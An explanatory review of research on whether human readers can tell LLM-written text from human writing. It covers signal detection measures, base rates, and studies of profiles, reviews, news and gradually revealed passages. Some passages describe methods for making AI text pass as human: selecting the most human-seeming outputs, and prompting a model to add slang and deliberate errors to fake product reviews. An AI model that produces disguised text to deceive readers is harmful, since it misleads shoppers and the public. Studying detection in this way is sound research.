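# AI text mistaken for human writing: how well and how quickly readers detect it

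## What counts as detecting AI text, and how it is measured

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and write by predicting what comes next. They run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which people use to write emails, essays, product reviews, news items and social media posts. Readers often mistake this text for human writing. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (Geng and Poibeau, 2025) traces the confusion back to GPT-2, a 2019 model that predates these chatbots and whose output already gave people some trouble.

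People typically encounter AI text briefly, with nothing prompting them to ask who wrote it. For example, someone might scroll to a restaurant post written by an LLM, read it once and move on. They failed to notice that it was AI text, but they also weren't trying to. A researcher who showed them the same post and asked "human or machine?" would instead be measuring whether they can detect AI text when prompted.

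Studies of the subject deal with three separate questions: whether the reader wondered about the text's origin at all, whether their origin judgement (whether a person or a machine wrote the text) was correct, and whether their veracity judgement (whether the text is true) was correct. The last two can have different answers, because machine-written text can be accurate and human-written text can be false. For example, a reader who recognises that an LLM wrote an accurate summary of a bus timetable, and distrusts it for that reason, is right about its origin but wrong about its accuracy. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Eroding the Truth-Default*, measured the two judgements separately by giving 154 people news fragments and two sliders, one running from "Definitely Human-Written" to "Definitely Machine-Generated" and the other from "Completely Fake" to "Completely Legitimate".

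### Whether the reader wonders

Researchers studying lies encountered the problem of unsuspecting audiences long before LLMs. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher at the University of Oklahoma, proposes in his truth-default theory that people believe others unless something triggers suspicion, and that otherwise deceit does not even occur to them. Levine reports in *When to believe lies* that people averaged 54% correct across hundreds of lie-detection studies, where guessing would give 50%, and that they leaned towards belief even when the researchers had told them to expect lies.

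Levine's theory is about honesty, and a post written by an LLM may be honest, so applying the theory to who wrote a text takes an extra step. An apology or a dating profile implies that the sender wrote it, and accepting that without question looks like the same habit the theory describes. Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023) describes how Jeff Hancock, a deception researcher at Stanford University, started from this parallel. The readers his team tested did barely better than chance. Levine (2026) himself applied the theory to AI and misinformation in *Automated Trust*.

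Measuring whether people wonder is awkward, because asking "did AI write this?" supplies the missing trigger. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, found an indirect way. They showed 647 Americans an email and asked for impressions of its sender. Some participants learned that the sender had written it, some that AI had, some that the origin was uncertain, and some heard nothing about origin. If people weigh up the possibilities, the impression they form without knowing should be a weighted average of the two informed ones:

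I(unknown) = p(human) × I(human) + p(AI) × I(AI)

If readers rate a sender 6 out of 7 when they know a person wrote the message and 4 when they know AI did, an average rating of 5.5 from readers told nothing would imply that they put the chance of AI at 25%. In the actual experiment, readers told nothing gave ratings virtually indistinguishable from those for human-written messages, which implies a chance near zero. Yet 46% of the participants said they had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. Molnar, in an article for the University of Michigan, concludes that the possibility of AI authorship does not cross most people's minds when they read a personal message. That is the likeliest explanation, but readers who considered AI and dismissed the idea would have given the same ratings.

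The other way to measure detection is to look for readers who suspect AI without being asked. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) collects Amazon reviews in which customers say they suspect a book is AI-generated. The reviews alone do not establish whether the customers were right, and the paper leaves open how many of them were.

### What counts as AI text

A reader's guess about whether a person or an AI wrote a text can be marked right or wrong only if the text has a clear origin, and much current writing doesn't. Geng and Poibeau found no consistent definition of "LLM-generated text" in the research. One definition they quote covers any text "produced, modified, or extended by a machine", which would include a student's own essay after an LLM had corrected the grammar. People also edit LLM drafts and pick up LLM vocabulary in their own writing and speech. Detection studies mostly avoid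 these complications by labelling each text as either human or machine, and they usually generate the machine texts with the most common and direct prompts.

A two-way test gives a clear score when each text was written entirely by a person or entirely by an LLM, but such clear-cut cases are unusual. If a person outlines a text, an LLM drafts it and the person then rewrites about half of it, neither "human" nor "AI" is clearly right or wrong.

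### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

When researchers know which texts are AI-written, they borrow their measures from signal detection theory, developed in the 1950s to study judgements from noisy evidence, such as whether a faint tone sounded. The hit rate is the share of AI-written texts that a reader correctly calls AI. The false alarm rate is the share of human-written texts that the reader wrongly calls AI. Chance level is the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 50% when half the texts are AI-written and there are two possible answers.

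A hit rate on its own says very little, since a reader who calls everything AI scores 100%. The theory deals with this by supposing that every text leaves the reader with an impression of how machine-like it is. The impressions from human texts form one bell curve and those from AI texts another, further along the same scale and overlapping with it. The reader sets a threshold somewhere on the scale and says "AI" to whatever lands above it. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations:

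d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the reader cannot tell the two kinds of text apart.

Suppose a weak reader catches 60% of AI texts and wrongly flags 40% of human ones. The reader's d′ is the difference between the z-scores of those two rates, 0.25 − (−0.25), or about 0.5. A strong reader who catches 90% and wrongly flags 5% has a d′ of 1.28 − (−1.64), or about 2.9. Now suppose the weak reader becomes more suspicious, catching 80% of AI texts and wrongly flagging 63% of human ones. The hit rate is much higher, but d′ is still about 0.5 because only the reader's threshold for calling a text AI has changed.

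Scoring choices affect the result. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), participants judging their teammates could answer "Not sure", and the researchers excluded those answers from d′. They also adjusted perfect scores, because z(100%) is infinite. They used a common correction that adds half a hit and one extra text, so ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 95%. This correction noticeably affects d′ when each person judges only a few texts.

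### How common AI text is

How far to trust a reader's verdict depends on the base rate, the share of AI-written texts among all the texts the reader meets. The base rate does not enter into hit and false alarm rates, because each describes how the reader handles only one kind of text. Laboratory experiments commonly set the base rate at half. Suppose that outside the laboratory it is one in ten, and that each reader goes through 1,000 texts, 100 by LLMs and 900 by people. The weak reader flags 60 of the AI texts and 360 of the human ones, so an "AI" verdict is right 60 times in 420, about 14%. The strong reader flags 90 and 45, so an "AI" verdict is right about 67% of the time.

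| | Weak reader | Strong reader |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60% | 90% |
| False alarm rate | 40% | 5% |
| d′ | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| "AI" verdicts that are right, if half the texts are AI | 60% | 95% |
| ... if one in ten is | 14% | 67% |
| ... if one in a hundred is | 1.5% | 15% |

A quicker way to do these sums is to work with odds. An "AI" verdict multiplies the odds that the text is AI-written by the reader's hit rate divided by their false alarm rate. That ratio is 1.5 for the weak reader and 18 for the strong one, so odds of 1 to 9 become 1.5 to 9 after the weak reader's verdict and 18 to 9 after the strong reader's.

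The base rate also affects where a sensible reader should put the threshold. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, a handbook chapter, derives the best position. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, it lies above the average human text by

d′/2 + ln(human share ÷ AI share) / d′

standard deviations. With one AI text in ten, the strong reader should set it at 2.2, which would catch about 76% of AI texts and flag little more than 1% of human ones. For the weak reader the formula gives 4.6, far beyond almost anything an LLM or a person would write. In other words, a weak reader who wants to be right as often as possible should never call anything AI, and will then be right nine times in ten.

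When most text is human-written, readers who are poor at detecting AI text lose little by assuming a human author. A rival to truth-default theory in deception research explains trust similarly, arguing that people tend to believe others because they think most statements are honest and the clues to lying are poor. On that account, readers should grow warier as they learn how common AI text is, whereas truth-default theory holds that something must trigger their doubt. Nearly half of Zhu and Molnar's participants had recently used AI for their own messages, yet participants apparently did not suspect that others had done the same. This fits truth-default theory better, unless they thought their own AI use was unusual.

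Mistakes are rarely equally bad, though. Landy's example is the airport baggage screener, who should stop many harmless suitcases because missing a bomb is so much worse. Similarly, someone about to send money to a stranger should become suspicious sooner than someone reading a recipe. Landy adds that people set their thresholds poorly when one category is much more common than the other, so laboratory hit rates should be applied to a social media feed with caution. A perfect judge who had thought 20% of texts were AI-written, then learned that 80% were, would multiply the odds that any given text is AI-written by 16. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses that figure as the yardstick for LLMs that judge authorship.

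### One text or two

In some experiments, readers see a single text and judge whether a person or an LLM wrote it. In others, they see one text by each and judge which is which. The paired task is easier. A stiff paragraph on its own may come from an LLM or from a stiff writer, so the reader has to decide how machine-like a text must be before calling it AI. When two answers to the same question appear together, the reader only has to pick the more machine-like one.

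The size of the advantage follows from the two bell curves. On single texts, an unbiased reader puts the threshold halfway between the peaks and is right with probability Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. On pairs, the reader compares two impressions, whose difference averages d′ and has a standard deviation of √2 because both impressions vary. The difference favors the correct answer with probability Φ(d′/√2). A score of 87.6% on pairs corresponds to a d′ of about 1.63 and a score of about 79% on single texts. The weak reader's 60% on single texts would become 64% on pairs.

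The textbook method for putting single-text and paired tasks on one scale is to divide the paired z difference by √2 (*Signal Detection Theory*, a University of Birmingham handout for research students). Researchers do not always do this. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) gave 3,824 people one pair each and reported the difference without dividing it, so their d′ of 0.77 for people picking out GPT-5's answer is equivalent to about 0.54 in a single-text study. The conversion is approximate, because the predicted √2 advantage for paired tasks sometimes does not appear when people have to tell two things apart, as Langley (2006) notes in *d' is not appropriate for contrasting yes-no and forced-choice recognition*.

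A reader might score at chance because the texts contain no usable difference or because the reader misses one. To find out which, Zhao and colleagues also trained simple statistical models on features such as length, typing errors and punctuation. These models told human answers from GPT-4's with 98.3% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 92.5%, well above what the human judges managed on the same pairs. The difference was smaller with GPT-5, but most of what people missed was still detectable. The texts were short answers to questions about characters in a story, and the gap might be narrower for other kinds of writing.

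### How quickly

"How quickly do readers notice?" has at least five meanings in the research because studies measure exposure, or how much a reader has had to judge from, in different units.

The simplest measure of speed is the number of seconds a reader takes to judge a text. Loth and colleagues logged this for each participant. The time includes moving the sliders, and participants already know they are looking for AI text, so it cannot show how long an unprompted reader would take to wonder whether a machine wrote a text.

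Text length is easier to control, since researchers can cut passages to size. In theory, longer texts help readers. If every paragraph gave new, independent evidence, d′ would grow with the square root of the number of paragraphs. The weak reader's d′ would then rise from 0.5 on one paragraph to 1.0 on four, and accuracy would rise from 60% to 69%. The real gain is probably smaller, because paragraphs by the same author resemble one another. AI detectors, the programs that estimate whether an LLM wrote a text, also tend to do worse on short passages, according to Geng and Poibeau. They quote an argument from information theory that detection requires more text as LLMs come closer to human writing.

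A finer measure counts the sentences someone reads before judging a text to be AI-written. Speed and accuracy trade off directly here, and a reader who flags every text at the first sentence looks very fast. The count is therefore meaningful only alongside the number of human-written texts the same reader flagged.

In live conversation, detection speed is measured in minutes of chat. Because the reader can question the other party, five minutes of shrewd questions may yield more evidence than an hour of small talk, so a timed test measures the questioner's skill as well as the machine's.

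In real cases, where a magazine or journal has published AI text as a person's work, detection speed is the number of days until someone exposes it. One person who looks closely enough can expose the text, perhaps by checking a name or a reference instead of the prose, so the delay is weak evidence of how other readers fared. The average delay among known cases is almost certainly shorter than the true average, because it leaves out cases that nobody has exposed.

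## Experiments asking ordinary readers who wrote a text

In most detection experiments, researchers collect texts by people, have an LLM write similar ones, and show members of the public one text at a time, asking who wrote it. Many recruit participants through websites such as Prolific, where people do short tasks for pay. Each participant judges anything from four texts to fifty or more, and the researchers compare the share of correct answers with chance.

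### The wrong cues that readers share

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, ran six experiments with about 4,600 people. They used short self-descriptions from Airbnb, the dating site OkCupid and the freelancing site Guru.com. The researchers trained GPT-2 and GPT-3, two forerunners of ChatGPT, on tens of thousands of real profiles from these sites and had them write new ones. They told participants that users had written some of the profiles and an AI system had written the others. Participants then rated 12 or 16 profiles, half of them by AI and none longer than 90 words, on a scale from "definitely AI-generated" to "definitely human-written".

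In the three main experiments, participants were right 50 to 52% of the time. Half of those judging dating profiles could earn a $3 bonus, more than twice their basic pay, for getting nine out of twelve right, but they did no better than the rest. Half of those judging freelancers' profiles learned after every answer whether it was correct, which also made no difference. However, *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts (2025)* describes later training with feedback that did improve detection.

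Participants agreed with one another slightly more often than guessers would but were still wrong half the time, so they must have shared some mistaken ideas about what AI text looks like. They said that mentions of family life, the word "I" and a warm tone suggested a person, while a flat, impersonal style suggested a machine. Some attributed grammar mistakes to a poor AI, and others to a person.

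People are often wrong about why they decided something, so the researchers also measured about 180 features of the profiles. They then compared the features that made readers suspect AI with the features that were actually more common in AI profiles.

| If a profile had more of this | Odds that readers suspected AI | Odds that AI had written it |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | up 8% | up 47% |
| Nonsense | up 11% | up 23% |
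| Grammatical mistakes | up 5% | down 15% |
| Long words | up 3% | down 22% |
| Contractions such as "I'm" | down 5% | up 13% |
| Words like "I" and "my" | down 8% | no clear change |
| Words about family | down 9% | no clear change |

Readers correctly treated repetition and nonsense as signs of AI writing, but they gave repetition far too little weight. They took grammatical mistakes, long words and contractions as signs of the wrong kind of author. They also relied on "I" and family words, which did not help distinguish AI text from human text.

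The profiles did contain usable clues. The researchers asked another 1,300 people to mark profiles as repetitive or nonsensical, without asking who had written them. A rule that classified a profile as AI-written if at least a third of its raters had marked it was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for people asked to judge directly whether AI had written a profile. Some of that gain probably came from combining two or three opinions on each profile. Nonsense has also become a less useful clue as LLMs have improved.

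Readers share the same wrong ideas about what human writing looks like, and someone can exploit those ideas. Jakesch and colleagues trained programs to predict which profiles people would take for human. The predictions were right only about 58% of the time. The researchers then generated many profiles and kept the 20% that the programs rated most human. Readers took 65.7% of these for human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written. One of the selected freelancer profiles describes a mother of three and grandmother of two from Iowa who loves to tell stories, but doesn't say what work she does. The researchers fooled readers more often by choosing among an LLM's outputs, without needing a better LLM. In Stanford HAI's account of the research, Hancock calls such text "more human than human" and worries that machines could use it to deceive people.

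In *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence (2023)*, participants judging questionnaire answers also took "I" and expressions of emotion as signs of a human writer. They disagreed about whether a well-structured answer pointed to a person or a machine.

### Experiments with newer models

In some recent experiments, ordinary readers did better than chance. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, gave 214 people a pool of 500 texts in ten genres, half by people and half by LLMs. They discarded poor-quality answers, and about 59% of the remaining 7,943 judgements were correct. That is about as accurate as the weak reader in the previous section.

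The 59% average depends on the mix of texts, because participants did better on structured, factual formats than on more complex genres and found some LLMs easier to spot than others. Participants could choose descriptions such as "monotony" or "lack of cohesion" to justify a verdict. They tended to choose these for texts they called AI, but giving reasons hardly improved their accuracy. Two AI detectors reached 88% on the same texts, so readers were missing clues that software could find.

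Readers scored higher still on hotel reviews, averaging 64.8% across the 7,066 results that a public online quiz had recorded by 20 July 2026. The quiz, described in Lancaster University's *Text editions* (2026), shows each visitor 15 positive reviews drawn at random from a bank of 400 and asks whether each is human or AI. Anyone can take it, as often as they like, and most results came after a *Guardian* feature linked to it. People who follow such a link are probably more interested in the question than most, and some groups take the quiz as part of their training.

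In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, readers could not tell AI-written product reviews from human ones. The researchers studied how people write on Amazon, then told OpenAI's o1 model to copy those habits by using slang, uneven lengths, the occasional word in capitals and about five mistakes in every ten reviews. They asked 288 British adults, from a sample balanced by age, sex and ethnicity, to imagine working in Amazon's quality assurance department and to judge 50 reviews, half of them written by o1.

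Participants classified 50.8% of the reviews correctly. They judged 65.8% of the real reviews and 64.2% of the AI ones to be real, so a review's origin made almost no difference to their answer. Their average confidence was 67 on a scale where most people would read 50 as unsure, and more confident participants were no more accurate.

The number of stars mattered much more to participants. The higher a real review's rating, the more often they wrongly called it fake (a correlation of −0.72 between rating and accuracy), and the higher an AI review's rating, the more often they caught it (0.75). Both results follow from distrust of enthusiastic reviews. The instructions may have encouraged this distrust by labelling the answers "Real" and "Fake". A shopper who calls a gushing review "fake" may mean that a person was paid to praise the product, which is a judgment about the review's honesty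 rather than about whether AI wrote it.

In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) had participants rate news fragments on a separate slider for each of the two questions, as in their earlier study. Across 2,318 judgements of origin, the average ratings of machine-written and human-written fragments differed by only 0.04 standard deviations. Fragments from each of the six LLMs averaged between 0.44 and 0.55, where 0.5 is the middle of the slider. Loth and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably tell the difference.

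Their data are weaker than that conclusion suggests, because about 98% of the fragments were machine-written. If the judgements were split in the same proportion, only about 46 were of human text. With so few, the true difference could easily be as large as a third of a standard deviation, or about 57% accuracy, which is not far from the TURING result. The published counts also conflict, since 1,054 participants judging at least five fragments each would have made more than 5,000 judgements.

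Other papers from the same project report different results. In a January 2026 analysis of 918 judgements, Loth and colleagues reported that GPT-4's text scored 0.20 on a scale where 0 meant human, so readers mostly took it for human writing. In August, *Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reported 2,438 judgements from 504 people, who recognised 58.4% of AI content. They recognised 58.6% of the false AI-written fragments but only 44.6% of the truthful ones, perhaps because they took a believable story as evidence of a human author. The reported correlation between familiarity with fake news and better judgements of origin was 0.35 in April but below 0.12 in August. The project supports the broad claim that readers are poor at telling human news from LLM news, but its exact figures are not reliable.

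### Text that a person wrote and an LLM edited

Many people write a draft themselves and ask a chatbot to improve it. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small open model, Gemma 3, rewrite six LinkedIn posts from before 2020. Each of 214 participants read one original post and three AI-edited ones. They first rated how trustworthy the posts were, with no mention of AI, then saw them again and rated how strongly they agreed that a person had written each one without AI.

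Joos and colleagues conclude that readers could not reliably detect the editing, because only 49.1% of the judgements were correct. That figure understates how well readers could tell the posts apart, partly because it counts "don't know" as a wrong answer. Among participants who gave a verdict, 50% called the AI-edited posts AI and 25% called the originals AI, so readers were twice as likely to suspect an edited post as an original. Their reluctance to call posts AI also lowered their score, since three posts in four were AI-edited and a participant who called everything AI would have scored 75%. The 25% comes from only six original posts, so one or two unusual ones could have shifted it.

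Separate hit and false alarm rates make these experiments easier to compare. The table leaves out "don't know" answers for the LinkedIn posts, but Jakesch and colleagues counted "not sure" as suspecting AI.

| Experiment | AI texts called AI | Human texts called AI | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues, ordinary AI profiles | 48% | 48% | 0.0 |
| Jakesch and colleagues, AI profiles chosen to seem human | 34% | 48% | −0.4 |
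| Meng and colleagues, product reviews | 36% | 34% | 0.0 |
| Joos and colleagues, AI-edited LinkedIn posts | 50% | 25% | 0.7 |

At a d′ of 0.7, a reader with no bias towards either answer would be right about 63% of the time. Oddly, the lightest use of AI was the easiest to detect. One likely reason is that Meng and colleagues worked hard to disguise their AI reviews, while the LinkedIn prompts were the sort that ordinary users type. One LinkedIn prompt did ask the models not to sound like AI, but participants spotted 44.6% of those posts, compared with 38.7% when the prompt said only "Refine this post."

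Readers seem especially reluctant to conclude that AI wrote an entire text. *LLM or Human? (2026)* asked readers whether research paper abstracts were written by a person, written by an LLM, or written by a person and edited by an LLM. They did no better than chance, and only about 10% of their answers were that an LLM had written the whole abstract. Of 32 abstracts written entirely by humans, readers judged 14 to be human and 15 to be LLM-edited. A two-way question would have forced those 15 answers into "human" or "AI", and the score would have depended on which one readers chose.

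### What happens when researchers combine the studies

People often quote two reviews of the field as showing that humans perform at chance, but the reviews' evidence on text is more limited than their headline numbers suggest.

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 55.5% across AI-made sound, images, video and text. Only 15 of the accuracy results were for text, and they averaged 52%. Their 95% confidence interval, the range of averages that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 37% to 66%, so they don't show whether readers are right more often than wrong. The review included only high-quality fakes, which leaves out the clumsy ones that people notice easily, and its searches ended in October 2024.

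Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, covered 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026. The studies were too different to average, so Ramos estimated a confidence interval for each result and counted how many lay clearly above 50%. Only 2 of the 24 text results did.

That count depends heavily on how Ramos worked out the intervals. Ramos treated the number of raters as the sample size, however many texts each person had judged. By this method a result lies clearly above chance only if accuracy is higher than

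50% + 98% / √n

where n is the number of raters. With eight raters, they would have to be right about 85% of the time. With two, even a perfect score would not be enough. In one study, two people who assess applicants to a physical therapy course identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, and it still did not count as clearly above chance. Seven of the text studies had eight raters or fewer.

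Many of the raters were also specialists, such as surgeons, radiologists and university lecturers, whose results are weak evidence about the public. Five of the text studies tested groups of 80 or more students or members of the public. Four, on restaurant reviews, social media accounts and mixed texts, found accuracy at or near chance. In the fifth, 576 Hungarian adults identified the author of short narratives correctly 66% of the time. Ramos searched one database and screened only the first 1,200 of 22,541 records, so the review may have missed relevant work, particularly from computer science.

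Both reviews suggest that people recognise AI voices more easily than AI text. The Lancaster quiz results fit this pattern, with 69.8% for short speech recordings and 64.8% for hotel reviews, but the quizzes differ too much for a controlled comparison, according to Lancaster University's *Original editions* (2026).

### How the design affects the scores

The biggest difference from daily life is that participants know, or soon learn, that they are looking for AI text, so these experiments overstate how well people usually detect it. Joos and colleagues call their own detection rate a plausible upper bound for this reason. Ramos's review includes an experiment that varied whether participants were warned. Kober and colleagues had 21 women converse with virtual partners, and those who knew that the partner might be an AI were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not. The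 sample is tiny and the task was a conversation, but the difference is in the expected direction. The effect could be very large for text too. For example, if half of readers can spot an AI post when asked, but only one in ten would wonder unprompted, about 5% would notice it in their feed.

Experiments that use equal numbers of human and AI texts make readers' suspicions look more reliable than they would be where AI text is rare. If one post in ten were AI-edited, for example, the LinkedIn readers' "AI" verdicts would be right only about 18% of the time. People who assume a human author would be right more often in that feed than in the experiments.

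Tests on old models probably overstate how well readers can detect current AI text, but a model's age is not the only factor. All six LLMs in *Can Humans Tell?* came out between 2022 and 2024, and in a study described in the previous section, simple statistical models were less accurate at telling people's answers from GPT-5's than from GPT-4's. But an old model can still be hard to spot if researchers prepare it well. Jakesch and colleagues trained theirs on the kind of profile it had to imitate, which an ordinary chatbot user would not do. Newer or more capable models are also not always harder to detect. Participants recognised 48.9% of the posts edited by Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 37.2% of those edited by the much smaller Gemma 3. Joos and colleagues suggest that Claude's writing is more polished but also more recognisable as AI. Readers may also be learning the style of popular chatbots,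 so scores from 2022 could understate how well readers do today.

Careful disguise makes AI text harder to detect. Someone who writes fake reviews for a living might take as much trouble as Meng and colleagues did, but many people who use AI type one line and post the result. Readers probably score higher than 50.8% on that kind of text. The Lancaster quiz, which includes reviews from prompts as bare as "Write a positive review of Hotel XYZ", recorded a higher score, although its self-selected visitors may explain some of the difference.

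Inattentive participants also push scores towards 50%. People who earn a fixed sum for a short task have a reason to hurry, and some may have a chatbot answer for them. In *A Penny for Your Prompts (2026)*, human raters suspected that LLMs had written 17.9% of the answers to a survey on Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and automatic checks agreed in 80% of those cases. If a fifth of the participants in a detection study answered at random and the rest were right 61% of the time, the overall score would be 59%. So careless answers can hide a small amount of skill but not a large one. People also skim in daily life, so hurried participants are fairly realistic readers.

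Experiments remove information that readers normally have. Joos and colleagues replaced the author's name with "Social Media User", and other studies present texts without account history or earlier messages. A friend who suddenly writes in flawless corporate prose is easier to suspect than a stranger who does, because readers can compare the message with the friend's earlier ones. These experiments therefore probably underestimate how well people can judge writers they know, if they think to ask whether AI wrote the text. The results apply much better to reviews or posts by strangers.

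An average near 50% could come from a crowd of guessers or from a crowd that includes a few excellent readers, and the spread of scores helps to separate the two. If everyone guessed on 50 reviews, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. In the product review study, the standard deviation was 8. Because the variances from luck and skill add, real differences between participants had a standard deviation of only about √(8² − 7²), or 4 points. A participant two standard deviations above the average would still have had a true accuracy of less than 60%. There were almost certainly no experts in that group, at least for reviews as well disguised as these.

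The same calculation for the Lancaster quiz gives real differences of about 8 points between visitors, which would put the best few percent above 80%. Part of that spread may come from visitors' tendency to favour one answer, since the quiz shows some of them mostly human reviews and others mostly AI ones. Recruiting more ordinary readers would be a slow way to find exceptional ones, but researchers who looked for people with experience found much higher scores. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), the non-experts performed at about chance, while the five experts were highly accurate. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 87.6% for 19 expert annotators across nine languages.

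## Experiments on reading time and text length

In the experiments described so far, participants saw a complete text and answered when they liked, so the results show how often readers notice AI text but not how soon. A few researchers have revealed texts gradually to see how much people need to read, and others have logged how many seconds each judgement took. The most careful of these experiments used GPT-2 and similar models from around 2019, which often contradicted themselves or went off topic within a few sentences. Current LLMs do this much less, so readers today probably need more text than the participants did.

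### Revealing a text a little at a time

Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, showed people the first 16 tokens of a web text, about a dozen words, and asked whether a person or a computer had written it. A token is a word or a piece of a word. After each guess, the researchers extended the text, to 32, 64, 128 and finally 192 tokens (roughly 150 words), and readers could change their answer each time. People had written half of the texts and GPT-2 the other half.

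Workers on Mechanical Turk were right only about 50% of the time, even after seeing all 192 tokens. The researchers then went through ten examples with a group of 22 university students and gave them the same task. The students' accuracy rose as they saw more text, reaching 71.4% at full length. The examples probably helped, but the students also paid closer attention, passing 92% of the hidden attention checks compared with 83% for the workers.

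After 16 tokens, the students' most common answer by far was "possibly human", and most of their mistakes were AI texts that they took for human ones. By 192 tokens, they labeled about as many texts machine as human. They also needed much less text to decide on "human" than on "machine". One likely reason is that readers recognized a GPT-2 text by a particular slip, such as a false fact or a change of subject, and had to read far enough to reach it. Until then they assumed a human author, even though they knew that some of the texts came from a computer.

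Extra text therefore helps only if it contains something the reader can notice. An LLM chooses each token from a list of likely ones, and the researchers varied how unlikely GPT-2's choices could be. When they restricted it to the 40 most likely tokens, it made fewer odd choices, and the students were right only 64% of the time at full length, compared with 71% when it could choose any token. The restricted text was the easiest for a trained classifier to detect, at 88% accuracy, because the classifier could pick up the overuse of common words.

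Among the ten students who judged at least 20 texts, accuracy at full length ranged from 58% to 85%, so readers did not all notice AI writing after the same amount of text.

### The Real or Fake Text game

Researchers can measure more directly how quickly people notice AI by switching from a human author to an LLM partway through a text. In *RoFT* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2020), 200 Mechanical Turk workers read news articles one sentence at a time and tried to stop at the first sentence written by an LLM. Those who passed an attention check found the exact sentence 15.8% of the time, and on average guessed about two sentences too late. The researchers concluded that LLMs could fool people, "but typically only for one or two sentences".

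The average is weak evidence of how quickly players noticed AI text, because it includes guesses that came too early, which count as negative numbers. If one player stops three sentences early and another stops seven sentences late, their average is two sentences late, although neither noticed quickly. The passages also ended after ten sentences, which limited how late a guess could be.

For *Real or Fake Text?* (2023), Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues ran a much larger version of the game with 241 students in an artificial intelligence course at the University of Pennsylvania. The passages came from news articles, short stories, recipes and presidential speeches. A person wrote the first sentence of each passage, and in nine out of ten passages an LLM took over at a random point. After each sentence, the player either called it human and saw the next one, or called it machine-generated, which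 ended the round and revealed the answer.

Players earned five points for stopping at the first AI sentence and one point fewer for each sentence after that. If the LLM took over at sentence 5, for example, stopping there earned five points and stopping at sentence 9 earned one. Stopping before the first AI sentence earned nothing, because the player had mistaken human writing for AI writing.

Across 21,646 rounds, players found the exact switch to AI text 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% expected from guessing. In rounds that contained AI text, they stopped at an AI sentence 72.3% of the time. This second figure is weaker evidence of skill, because stopping at a random point would succeed about half the time and always waiting for the last sentence would succeed every time. Together, the two figures imply that in roughly half of the rounds with AI text, players flagged an AI sentence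 only after missing at least one earlier one.

The average score was 2.08 points, compared with 1.31 for random guessing. Someone who always flagged the last sentence without reading anything would average 1.5. Some students worked out that late guesses scored higher, so the researchers removed every run of five or more identical guesses from the data.

Players had trouble placing even an obvious switch. In some rounds the researchers continued a news article with part of an unrelated one instead of AI text, and players averaged only 2.75 out of 5 points. Players therefore lost some points on AI text because the game was difficult or their attention lapsed, not because the text was convincing.

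Players also chose a reason each time they stopped. They averaged more than 2.5 points when they said that a sentence defied common sense, contradicted an earlier one or was irrelevant, but only 1.78 when they cited bad grammar. Readers can notice contradictions and irrelevance only by comparing a sentence with earlier ones, which helps explain why they did better with more text. Text from larger models was harder to detect. With short stories, players averaged 2.26 points on text from the smallest version of GPT-2 and 1.65 on text from the largest.

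#### Time per round and practice

Players spent about six seconds on each sentence, and those who took longer over a round tended to earn more points. Longer sentences did not take them longer, so Dugan and colleagues suggest that players were thinking as well as reading. But the link between time and points could arise even if thinking did not help. The time covers every sentence in a round, so a player who kept going to sentence 9 would take longer than one who stopped at sentence 3, and later guesses earn more points on average. Comparing time per sentence among players who stopped at the same point would be a fairer test.

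Students in one of the course's two sections received the same extra credit whatever they scored. Students in the other earned extra credit in proportion to their points and received a detailed guide with annotated examples of AI errors. The second section improved with practice (the correlation between rounds played and score was 0.42), but the first did not (−0.06).

The second group received both the guide and the reward, and the first received neither, so the experiment can't show which made the difference. In the exit survey, having read the guide was the best predictor of a high score. This suggests that the guide made the difference, although keen students may have been more likely to read it. The second group also played more rounds, averaging 148 each against 46, partly because every extra round could earn credit. Their overall average score was only slightly higher, at 2.13 points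 against 1.97.

Having to decide about every sentence probably made players notice AI text much sooner than someone reading a news site would.

### Fast and slow judgements

Two studies from 2026 timed readers. In *Interrupting the Chain*, by Loth and colleagues, the median judgement of a news fragment took 34 seconds. Participants judged a fragment's origin correctly 47.8% of the time when they took 34 seconds or less and 56.4% when they took longer. Their judgements of whether the news was true were also more accurate when they took longer, at 74.1% compared with 67.3%.

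With about 1,200 judgements in each half, the 8.6-point gap is unlikely to be luck alone, but it may not show that slower readers were better at telling AI text from human writing. The published counts for six LLMs add up to 2,355 of the 2,438 judgements, so at least 96% were of AI text. Accuracy was therefore almost the same as the hit rate, and slower participants could have scored higher just by being more inclined to label any text as AI. The researchers did not test the difference statistically, and they describe it as exploratory.

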